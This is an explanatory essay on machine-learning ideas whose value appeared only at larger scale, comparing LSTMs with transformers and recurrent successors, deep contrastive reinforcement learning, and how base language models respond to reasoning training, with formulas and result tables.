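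The table has no column for compute because the network stayed the same size, but both improvements depended on it. Training with the modern methods took almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days in 1989. Finding those methods also took many trials, and a researcher in 1989 could not have run many at three days each. Other modern methods would not have helped this network. Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, mostly help much larger networks. A transformer of about the same size did worse than the old design.

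### Whether benchmarks discard good ideas

In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) describe this history as exaptation and partly blame benchmarks for the delay. They argue that an idea has to survive until its value shows, but a field that ranks everything by scores on shared tests drops ideas that score badly now. They call the resulting loss an "exaptation tax" and think it will be especially harmful in AI safety, where researchers don't yet agree on what to measure.

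Graphics chips fit the biological term exactly, since engineers built them for one purpose and AI researchers used them for another. So does the U-Net, a network built to outline structures in medical images and later used to generate pictures. Neural networks in general fit the term badly. LeCun's network recognized images in 1989, and the 2012 winner did the same job with far more data and compute, so the networks had hidden capacity to scale but kept the same function.

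Benchmarks also probably did not cause most of the harm. In 2003 Simard and colleagues used a neural network to get the best result yet on MNIST, a standard test of recognizing handwritten digits. They advised researchers above all to make the training set as large as possible, if necessary by adding distorted copies of the images. Although the test favored neural networks, most of the field went on using other methods for years. Neural networks finally won people over with their results on another benchmark, ImageNet.

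Lotfi and colleagues are more convincing about the disadvantage of starting late. A new approach has to compete with rivals that researchers have been tuning for years. Neural translation systems existed by 1997, but statistical ones led for a long time, until hardware, data and training methods had improved enough for the neural systems to win quickly. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks did eventually show which approach was better. Their account of generative adversarial networks, image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network, is also reassuring, because a conference accepted the 2014 paper that introduced them even though it made no claim to beat existing methods.

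The hardest objection, which Lotfi and colleagues raise themselves, is that nobody can observe the ideas that died out. All of their examples eventually succeeded. They reply that most people accept the case for protecting biodiversity even though conservationists can't say which lost species would have proved essential. That is a reason to keep some variety, but it doesn't establish the size of the tax.

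One could estimate how common hidden capacity to scale is by taking the ideas that lost in some past year, giving them present-day data and compute, and counting how many now beat the winners. Support vector machines would make a useful comparison. The usual kind compares training examples in pairs, so the computation it needs grows at least with the square of the number of examples, and a million photographs would probably have helped it much less than they helped a neural network.

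One of their examples, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has had something close to this test. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997, and it gathered citations slowly for a decade before it ran voice assistants used by millions of people. Transformers then replaced it in language modeling, and researchers have since measured how the two designs compare as compute grows.

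### How an advantage can grow with compute

The measurements use compute-equivalent gain, which earlier appeared as a single number. If two designs have different scaling exponents, the gain is a function of compute. Take the reducible loss of each design, meaning the part of its error above the floor in its scaling law, and suppose that with compute $C$ it is

$$L_{\text{old}}(C) = aC^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{new}}(C) = bC^{-\beta}.$$

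The gain $f(C)$ is the factor by which the new design can reduce its compute and still match the old design at $C$:

$$b\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-\beta} = aC^{-\alpha}.$$

Solving for $f(C)$ gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

When the exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. Most people have this case in mind when they say a new method is "three times as efficient". When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gain keeps rising with scale.

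In an invented example with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.06$, the exponent of $C$ is $1 - 5/6$, or one sixth. Each tenfold rise in compute then multiplies the new design's advantage by $10^{1/6}$, about 1.47, and a millionfold rise multiplies it by 10. Over the range by which AI developers have increased their training compute, a difference of only 0.01 between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ matters as much as a major invention.

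The same formula lets a design lose at small scale and win at large. Suppose the new design's reducible loss is 10% higher than the old one's at one unit of compute. To match the old design there, it needs almost five times as much compute, and most researchers would drop it. At 10,000 units the two are nearly level. At a million units the new design needs half as much compute as the old one, and at a trillion a twentieth. The two curves cross where $f(C) = 1$, at

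$$C^{*} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/(\beta-\alpha)} = 1.1^{100} \approx 14{,}000.$$

With a handicap of 5% instead of 10%, the crossing would come at about 130 units, a hundredth as many. When two exponents are this close, a small change in how well the new design is tuned greatly shifts the crossing point. A poor result in a small test can therefore mean that the design is bad, that it is good but badly tuned, or that the test was too small.

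### Transformers against LSTMs

An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each token. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and uses an operation called attention to compare tokens directly, however far apart they are.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes on the same web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the better loss of 2.5. When the fitted curves are extended to the compute budgets of 2017, the year transformers appeared, the transformer's estimated gain in compute efficiency is about 77-fold.

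The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. By the formula above, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold rise in the LSTM's compute. The fitted curves would cross at around $10^{13}$ operations, with the LSTM ahead below that. This crossing point is only a guess, because the fits use no data below $10^{16}$ operations, but it shows that the transformer did not need to be better at every size.

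Most other changes did not behave like this. Gundlach and colleagues tested them in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Adaptive optimizer (AdamW) instead of the older standard | 1.67 |
| Newer way of encoding word positions | 1.44 |
| Newer type of unit | 1.17 |
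| Different schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

A "retro" transformer with several of these parts changed back to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. The optimizer also made little difference to the exponent. The gains from the parts overlapped, so combining the results of single-part tests overstates progress. Multiplying the separate estimates predicts that the retro transformer would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in the Model T.

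One other change, to the training setup, also mattered more at larger scale. A 2020 study of scaling laws led developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that training data should grow just as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute budgets, this correction improved training efficiency by a factor of 3.7, and the change from LSTMs to transformers improved it by a factor of 352. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

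The transformer's 77-fold gain equals roughly three years of growth in compute budgets for notable models, which have grown about 4.1-fold a year. That is a large jump for one invention, but much of it came from the bigger budgets themselves. By the same calculation, a series of ever larger transformers of one fixed type becomes about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient compared with ordinary transformers. A forecaster who uses an old design as the baseline can therefore record rapid progress in algorithms even when there are no new inventions.

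These numbers come from very small models, transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, so the figures for 2017 and 2023 are long extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from all the changes they studied at 3,360 by 2023. When they widened or narrowed the gap between the exponents by 25%, keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations fixed, that total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

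The comparison may also understate how well the LSTM scales. The researchers tuned its learning rate as carefully as the transformer's, but they admit that searching other settings thoroughly at every size might have improved its scaling. They used a single layer, which did better than two in their tests. Following practice from before transformers, they also cut off the LSTM's learning signal after 32 tokens, whereas the transformer could learn from links across all 128 tokens of a training passage. This could explain some of the difference in slope. I don't expect these choices to explain a factor of 29, but the extrapolated figures depend heavily on the slope.

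### Whether recurrence was the limit

An LSTM is slow to train because each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a graphics chip cannot process a whole passage at once. The compute-equivalent gains of 7.9 and 29 leave this out because they are measured in arithmetic operations, not hours. They reflect how much the LSTM learned from each operation, which might depend on its fixed-size memory, the rest of the network, or both. Newer recurrent designs help to separate these explanations.

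The largest comparison involves the xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM from a group that includes Hochreiter. Its memory is a grid of numbers instead of a list, and the update rule is linear in the old memory, so a chip can process long stretches of text in parallel. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters for *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. The xLSTM had a lower loss than a transformer trained with the same compute, across nearly five orders of magnitude of compute.

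With 22 training tokens per parameter, about the most efficient ratio for a transformer, the exponents were almost the same, at 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. If anything, the transformer's slope is slightly steeper, but the xLSTM shows no sign of the old LSTM's large disadvantage. These exponents can't be compared with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because these fits do not subtract a floor.

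Beck and colleagues also found that the best models of both types at each compute budget fell close to a single line relating loss to model size. The xLSTM's advantage therefore seems to come from needing less computation, which allows a larger model on the same budget. The computation required for attention grows with the square of the text's length, while that for recurrence grows in proportion to the length. The advantage grew with longer passages, and the xLSTM also ran faster than a transformer of the same size on long texts. But the study tested the models' ability only by how well they predict text, and several of its authors work for NXAI, which develops the xLSTM.

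Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar result with a different design. In *Olmo Hybrid*, they fitted scaling laws to a transformer, a purely recurrent network (Gated DeltaNet), and a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The scaling exponents were statistically indistinguishable, but the hybrid learned more from the same data. A 7-billion-parameter version matched a comparable transformer on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after 49% fewer training tokens.

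Their projections for the purely recurrent network resemble the invented example above. At 1 billion parameters it needs more data than the transformer to reach the same loss, but at 70 billion it needs about 1.7 times less. This reversal is only weakly supported, because the largest model in the fits had about 1 billion parameters and the data could not establish any difference in exponents. Comparisons at a single size can't settle such questions. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), for example, matches the memory size of several recurrent designs, including Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, but trains them all at 1.3 billion parameters.

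Recurrence has a weakness, because a memory of fixed size can't hold everything. When Merrill and colleagues asked small networks to recall one entry from a long list, the recurrent network's accuracy fell to 68% with 128 entries, while the transformer's stayed nearly perfect. The transformer failed at a different task, keeping track of a value through a long series of changes. A hybrid of the two could do both tasks, which helps explain why developers use hybrids in large models such as Qwen 3.5.

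The tracking task also shows how a small change can release hidden capacity. For each new token, Gated DeltaNet multiplies part of what it has stored by a number between 0 and 1, so old information can only fade. Doubling one term in the formula extends the range to between −1 and 1, which lets the network also reverse the sign of a stored value. With the doubled term, the recurrent network was nearly perfect at every length tested, compared with 22% accuracy after 128 changes without it. The same change made almost no difference to recall, so the two versions would have looked equivalent in a test of recall alone.

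These successors differ from the 1997 LSTM in many ways, and most gave up its nonlinear memory update to make parallel training possible. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, kept the nonlinear update but calculated it in parallel. Their program starts with a guess for the memory at every position in the text, then repeatedly corrects all the guesses together. Three rounds were enough, and the method was up to 665 times faster than calculating one position at a time.

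This let the team, at Apple, train an LSTM and a related older design, the GRU, with about 7 billion parameters each. They compared perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, where lower is better:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 |
| Adapted LSTM | 9.16 |
| Adapted GRU | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

All four models scored close to chance on MMLU, so the result is mainly about predicting text. Still, an LSTM did slightly better than a transformer at this size, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that recurrence itself was what limited LSTMs.

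Danieli and colleagues had modified the old LSTM, however. To make the corrections computationally practical, they let each memory unit depend only on its own past and left the mixing of information to other layers. They also placed the LSTM inside a deep network modeled on a transformer, with some parts taken from Mamba. The LSTM that did so badly against transformers in the small-scale tests was a single layer without this surrounding network. The old design did have unused capacity, as Lotfi and colleagues would expect, but much of what made that capacity usable came from research on the designs that had replaced it.

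## Reinforcement learning networks that gained from depth after other parts changed

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and learns by trial and error, as training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. Many agents contain an actor network, which chooses the next action, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward an action will bring. The agents in this section control simulated robots, though developers also use reinforcement learning in the later training of language models.

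For years, reinforcement learning networks had only two to five layers, while networks for images and language had dozens or hundreds. In *D2RL*, Sinha, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated four-legged robot, which learned much more slowly with four layers than with two. With eight layers, its training also became less stable. In *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Jha and Kanezaki (2021) tried 25 combinations of depth and width on the same kind of robot. Wider layers nearly always helped, but adding layers, up to 16, did not reliably help and often hurt performance.

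One likely reason is that rewards carry little information. An agent may take thousands of actions before it receives one, yet training has to set millions of parameters. Another likely reason is that most critics learn by temporal differences. The critic adjusts its estimate for one moment to match the reward plus its own estimate for the next, so its errors get into the targets it learns from.

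### How image networks became deep

Image researchers had run into a similar problem earlier. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on its training images. The deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and let its extra layers pass their input along unchanged, but training failed to find that solution.

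Their remedy was the residual connection, which adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i).$$

Here $h_i$ is the signal entering block $i$, and $F_i$ is what the block's layers compute from it. The block only has to learn a correction to the signal. If no correction is useful, training can push $F_i$ toward zero, which is much easier than getting several layers to reproduce their input exactly.

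He and colleagues compared plain and residual networks with the same number of parameters on ImageNet:

| | Error with 18 layers | Error with 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual network | 27.88% | 25.03% |

With 18 layers, the two designs scored almost the same. Adding 16 layers made the residual network clearly better and the other network worse. The final scores at 18 layers did not predict this difference, although the residual network reached its score sooner. The benefit of depth also had a limit. On a smaller dataset, a 1,202-layer residual network trained without difficulty but made more test errors than a 110-layer one (7.93% against 6.43%), probably because it overfitted.

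Residual connections alone did not have the same effect in reinforcement learning. Sinha and colleagues added them to an agent that worked from camera images, and its early scores fell on all six tasks. When the agent received exact positions instead of images, its scores rose on four and fell on two.

### From 4 layers to 1,024

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) combined residual connections with a different way of training the critic in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, according to d'Oleire Uquillas in *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*.

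The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, dates from 2022. Its critic does not estimate rewards. One network turns a situation $s$ and an action $a$ into a list of 64 numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns a goal $g$ into a list of the same length, $\psi(g)$. The closer the two lists, the higher the score $f(s,a,g) = -\lVert \phi(s,a) - \psi(g) \rVert$. Training takes a batch of recorded moments and pairs each one with a state $g_i$ that the agent reached later in the same attempt. The critic has to pick out that state from among the later states of the other attempts in the batch, by minimizing

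$$-\log \frac{e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_j)}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the right answer. The actor then learns to choose actions that score highly for its goal. An attempt that misses its goal still reaches some other state, so failures also provide training examples.

The networks used four-layer residual blocks. Every layer included layer normalization, which rescales its signals to a standard range, and a smooth type of unit called Swish. Wang and colleagues deepened the actor and both parts of the critic together and tested them on ten tasks with a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The score is how many of 1,000 time steps the agent (or the object it has to move) spends near the goal.

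| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio | Added steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 | 59 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 | 60 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52 | 636 |
| Humanoid, U-maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 | 156 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 | 275 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 | 380 |
| Arm, bin picking | 38 | 219 | 5.7 | 181 |
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 2.5 | 454 |
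| Arm, hard pushing | 171 | 410 | 2.4 | 239 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 | 172 |

Wang and colleagues describe the gains as 2-fold to 50-fold. These ratios can mislead, because the largest one comes from the task that gained the fewest time steps. The humanoid on open ground is the most impressive result, because it gained the most time steps and also improved 52-fold.

Performance often jumped at what Wang and colleagues call a critical depth, which was 8 layers for the ant in the big maze and 64 for the humanoid in the U-maze. But up to 64 layers, they tested only depths of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The jump at 8 layers came from adding one block, but the jump at 64 came from adding eight at once, so performance may have risen gradually between 32 and 64. In the humanoid U-maze, scores kept improving at 256 and 1,024 layers, although training the actor became unstable at 1,024, so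 they limited it to 512. The deepest run took 134 hours, compared with about three hours for four layers.

Adding layers also changed how the agents moved. On open ground, a humanoid controlled by a four-layer network fell over or threw itself at the target, while one controlled by a 16-layer network walked there upright. In the U-maze, where a wall stands between the humanoid and its goal, an agent with 64 layers struggled and collapsed. The 256-layer agent learned to fold forward and propel itself over the wall, or to sit on top and worm its way across.

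Extra width helped much less than extra depth. In all three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared the two, an eight-layer network beat every four-layer network, including those eight times as wide. Making layers eight times as wide multiplies the connections between them by 64, so the eight-layer network was also far smaller than the widest four-layer ones.

### How depth made other changes useful

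Larger batches had done little for reinforcement learning, and some earlier work found that they did harm. In the humanoid task, they made almost no difference to a four-layer network, but they began to help as Wang and colleagues increased the depth to 64. This makes sense for a contrastive critic, because the rest of the batch supplies the wrong answers, so a bigger batch makes the right answer harder to pick out. A shallow network may be unable to learn from this harder task. Anyone who had tested larger batches before increasing depth would have had good evidence that they were not worth using.

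Deeper networks also collected better data, which made depth more useful for learning. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues had one network, the collector, act in the environment while a deep and a shallow network learned only from the data it collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. A deep network can therefore show no advantage if it has to learn from data that a shallow network collected.

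This resembles the citrate case, where an active transporter was of little use without earlier mutations. Each change in the bacteria had to arise by chance, but the researchers already had all the parts. Residual connections dated from 2015, layer normalization from 2016 and Swish from 2018, so someone could have combined them with contrastive learning in 2022.

### Where the capacity was

Removing layer normalization made the deep networks much worse, and replacing Swish with the more common ReLU unit greatly reduced the benefit of depth. Wang and colleagues conclude that both were essential, as were the residual connections. They also deepened the networks of several other algorithms:

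- Three agents that learn by temporal differences gained nothing beyond four layers, and in some cases got worse.
- Two methods that imitate the agent's own successful attempts failed on the humanoid and on the ant's big maze at any depth. One of them did improve with depth in the easy pushing task.
- A method that learns distances between states in a different way did not benefit.

A claim of hidden capacity needs a comparison, and these algorithms provide one because they received extra depth and gained much less. The comparison supports the claim that contrastive learning had a capacity for depth that temporal-difference methods, in their usual form, lacked. Latent Space, which interviewed the team, also attributed the result to the objective and not just depth.

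The capacity to gain from depth depended on both the architecture and the objective. The same stack of residual blocks helps with one objective and barely helps with another, and contrastive agents with ReLU units or without normalization gained far less. When a gain needs several parts at once, there is no correct way to divide the credit among them, and testing each part separately will make all of them look weak.

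Even the full combination failed in one setting, where the agents learned from fixed datasets of recorded behavior. Going from 4 to 64 layers sharply lowered scores in two of three environments and slightly raised them in the third. This may be partly because a deep network cannot improve a fixed dataset by exploring. That can't be the only reason, because the deep learner in the collector experiment did not explore either and still gained from depth.

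Temporal-difference critics may scale with a different combination of architecture and training. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) found almost no benefit across 13 control tasks from further deepening its critic, a U-shaped network that had helped at smaller depths. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large temporal-difference critics collapsed with most architectures. Neither a better architecture nor sparse training, which keeps changing the set of connections in use, was enough alone, but critics scaled much more stably when the two were combined.

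### How much the jumps depend on the score

Counting time steps near the goal exaggerates some improvements. An ant that crosses a maze in 990 steps and then stays at the goal scores about 10. If it learns to cross in 600 steps, it scores about 400, a 40-fold gain from a 39% cut in travel time. An ant that needs 1,001 steps scores zero, even if it was heading the right way. The change from falling to walking suggests that the scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. But a smoother measure, such as the agent's closest approach to the goal, would show how much the shallow networks had already learned.

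The clearest evidence on this comes from another group's paper, *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026), which used similar residual networks but trained the critic to predict when the agent would reach its goal. In the simplest version, the share of attempts in which the humanoid reached the target at least once rose from under 40% with 4 layers to 100% with 32. But its time near the target stayed negligible at every depth, because it lunged at the target and fell over. When the critic instead had to predict when the agent would match the goal for 32 steps in a row, both measures rose with depth.

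The size of the jump also depends on the baseline. Depth improved the contrastive agent 50-fold in one humanoid maze and 1,051-fold in the other. But in both mazes, a standard temporal-difference agent with small networks did about as well as the 64-layer contrastive agent and learned faster at first. The best score of any method in those mazes therefore jumped little or not at all.

### Later work that moved the critical depths

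The 2026 results support the finding that depth can help, but they make the critical depths look much less fundamental. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues' agent scored about 800 on the easy pushing task with 4 layers, while the contrastive agent needed 16 to do about as well. With 32 layers, their agent also beat the contrastive agent, which had up to 64 layers, by a wide margin in 7 of 12 environments.

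*ANCRe* (2026) kept the contrastive objective but changed the shortcut connections. In a standard residual network, each block's shortcut starts at that block's input. In *ANCRe*, the network learns how strongly each block should draw on every earlier one, which adds very few parameters. On four of the original tasks, 16 layers with learned shortcuts matched or beat 64 layers with standard ones, so much of the original networks' depth was apparently compensating for poorly arranged shortcuts.

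The substitute for depth that needed the least compute was a change to the critic's input. In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), whose team includes two of the original researchers, had the critic judge short sequences of actions, usually three, instead of single actions. In the ant's hardest maze, a 2-layer network trained this way matched a 16-layer one trained on single actions. For the humanoid, the sequences helped or did no harm at every depth tested. They also raised scores on fixed datasets, where depth had mostly failed to help. The average gain there in manipulation tasks was 32%. Korniak and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra information that three actions give about where the agent is heading.

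A depth sweep in 2022 would have revealed some of this capacity with little compute. On open ground, 16 layers were enough for the humanoid to walk, and training took under three and a half hours, compared with about an hour and a half for 4 layers. In the U-maze, the same sweep would have shown little improvement below 64 layers, so stopping at 32 would have seemed reasonable.

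## Language models that respond differently to the same reasoning training

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for making one. The architecture hardly changed. DeepSeek took a base model and trained it further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some base models improve enormously under this training, while others with similar starting scores barely improve.

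### How a base model became a reasoning model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models, R1-Zero and the more polished R1. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had 671 billion parameters and had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. R1-Zero saw no worked examples in its reinforcement learning. It wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program gave each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong (a second reward, for correct layout, does not matter here). The strength with which training then promoted an answer was

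$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the 16 answers. If four are correct, each of them gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A lone correct answer gets 3.87. If all 16 are wrong, there is no difference to learn from and the problem teaches the model nothing. The method therefore depends on a base model that already gets some of the problems right occasionally.

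On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. An early account, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives 71.0% as the final score. Either way the gain looks about fivefold, but 15.6% is a low baseline. DeepSeek had also used the same base model for V3, an ordinary chatbot, which did considerably better than that:

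| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

R1-Zero scored twice as high as V3 on AIME and about the same on knowledge, but was much worse at following instructions. R1's additional training stages reversed most of that decline.

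R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. Its accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The model probably had some of the ability behind that jump earlier, but the old limit cut some of its answers short.

The results depended heavily on the base model. DeepSeek had first tried the same kind of training on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve, and DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a sufficiently large base model. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary instruction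 training.

DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on web pages that included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it might have picked up some of its reasoning from them. But the smaller Qwen2-Math-7B could not have copied a reasoning model's working, because it came out in August 2024, before o1.

### Two models and an arithmetic game

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gave identical training to two base models with about three billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

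Qwen and Llama began with similarly low scores. Around training step 30 of 250, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

The two models worked differently in a way that was not visible in their scores. Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to look for four habits in the answers: checking results, backtracking when an approach fails, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen's answers contained far more of all four than the small Llama's. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters generally showed more of these habits than the small Llama, but still backtracked little.

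To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on extra material before the reinforcement learning and varied what the material contained.

| Extra material for Llama | Countdown result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Examples with the reasoning left empty or replaced by filler | About 30–35% |
| Examples that show the habits | As good as Qwen or better |
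| Examples that show the habits but reach wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| Mathematical web text rich in the habits | About as good as Qwen |
| Similar text with few of the habits | Little improvement |

The wrong-answer examples are the most informative, because Llama can't have learned correct solutions from them. The filler rules out the explanation that Llama only needed encouragement to write longer answers. When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking and reduced the other two.

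Like Qwen, Llama had hidden capacity, with most of what it needed already in place. It gained just as much as Qwen once it had the habits, and the enriched web text came to only 8.3 million tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining (the first, general training on text).

The evidence comes from two small models and one game, Countdown, which particularly rewards players who try something, notice that it fails and go back. Other habits may matter more than these in writing or law. Still, anyone could have counted these habits in the base models' answers before training, and the model that later improved more would have had the higher count.

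### Whether the training adds ability

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already does now and then, it may add no new ability at all. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on a test per attempt. After training, it solves 60% of the problems every time and the rest never. With one attempt per problem, training raises the score from 5% to 60%. With 18 attempts, the base model matches that score, and with 64 it reaches 96%, while the trained model still solves 60%. The training has made the model far more useful but reduced the number of problems it can ever solve.

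Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found roughly this pattern in real models. They tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the original models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, a base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version could.

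Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare correct answers. Among the hardest solvable problems, 24 of 25 on a grade-school test and five of six on AIME had at least one correct chain of reasoning. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

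Distillation, which means training on another model's solutions, had a different effect. A model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every $k$. Similarly, DeepSeek found that a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning and 72.6% through distillation from R1. A poor response to reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that a base model has little room to improve.

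Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake its base model. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained each model until it stopped improving, and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They built a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved during its pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of grade-school mathematics problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%, although some early runs failed to improve. Pass@32 also rose substantially. It fell during reinforcement learning only if the model had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate worked solutions. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning causes the narrowing.

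That can't fully explain Yue's results, because the mathematics models in that study also went straight from base model to reinforcement learning. The number of attempts may explain part of the disagreement, because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 and some of Yue's base models moved ahead only beyond that point. It also seems easier to broaden the abilities of a barely trained model than those of one trained on trillions of tokens.

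Chess makes the effects of reasoning training easier to examine because researchers can calculate the probability a model assigns to every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it also raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three, but it strengthened wrong moves too. Strengthening both correct and wrong moves helps explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models.

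Shen and colleagues describe the rare moves as "nearly absent" before reinforcement learning. But a model that gives a move a 4% probability has a nearly 50% chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts. Yue and colleagues could fairly say the model already had that ability.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability, and the answer depends on the length of the task. A base model that gets each step of a 50-step proof right 80% of the time completes the proof about once in 70,000 attempts, so even pass@256 is below half a percent. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model completes the proof 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it could not finish the proof. Getting familiar steps right more often can therefore amount to a new ability on long tasks, and tests made of short problems will tend to miss this.

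Shen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues. On some problems, models suddenly began to succeed, much like the grokking seen in small networks. On others, training failed outright.

### When random rewards help

Some language models improve at math even when trained with meaningless rewards, which is evidence of latent ability. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points using random rewards, compared with 29.1 points using correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from meaningless rewards.

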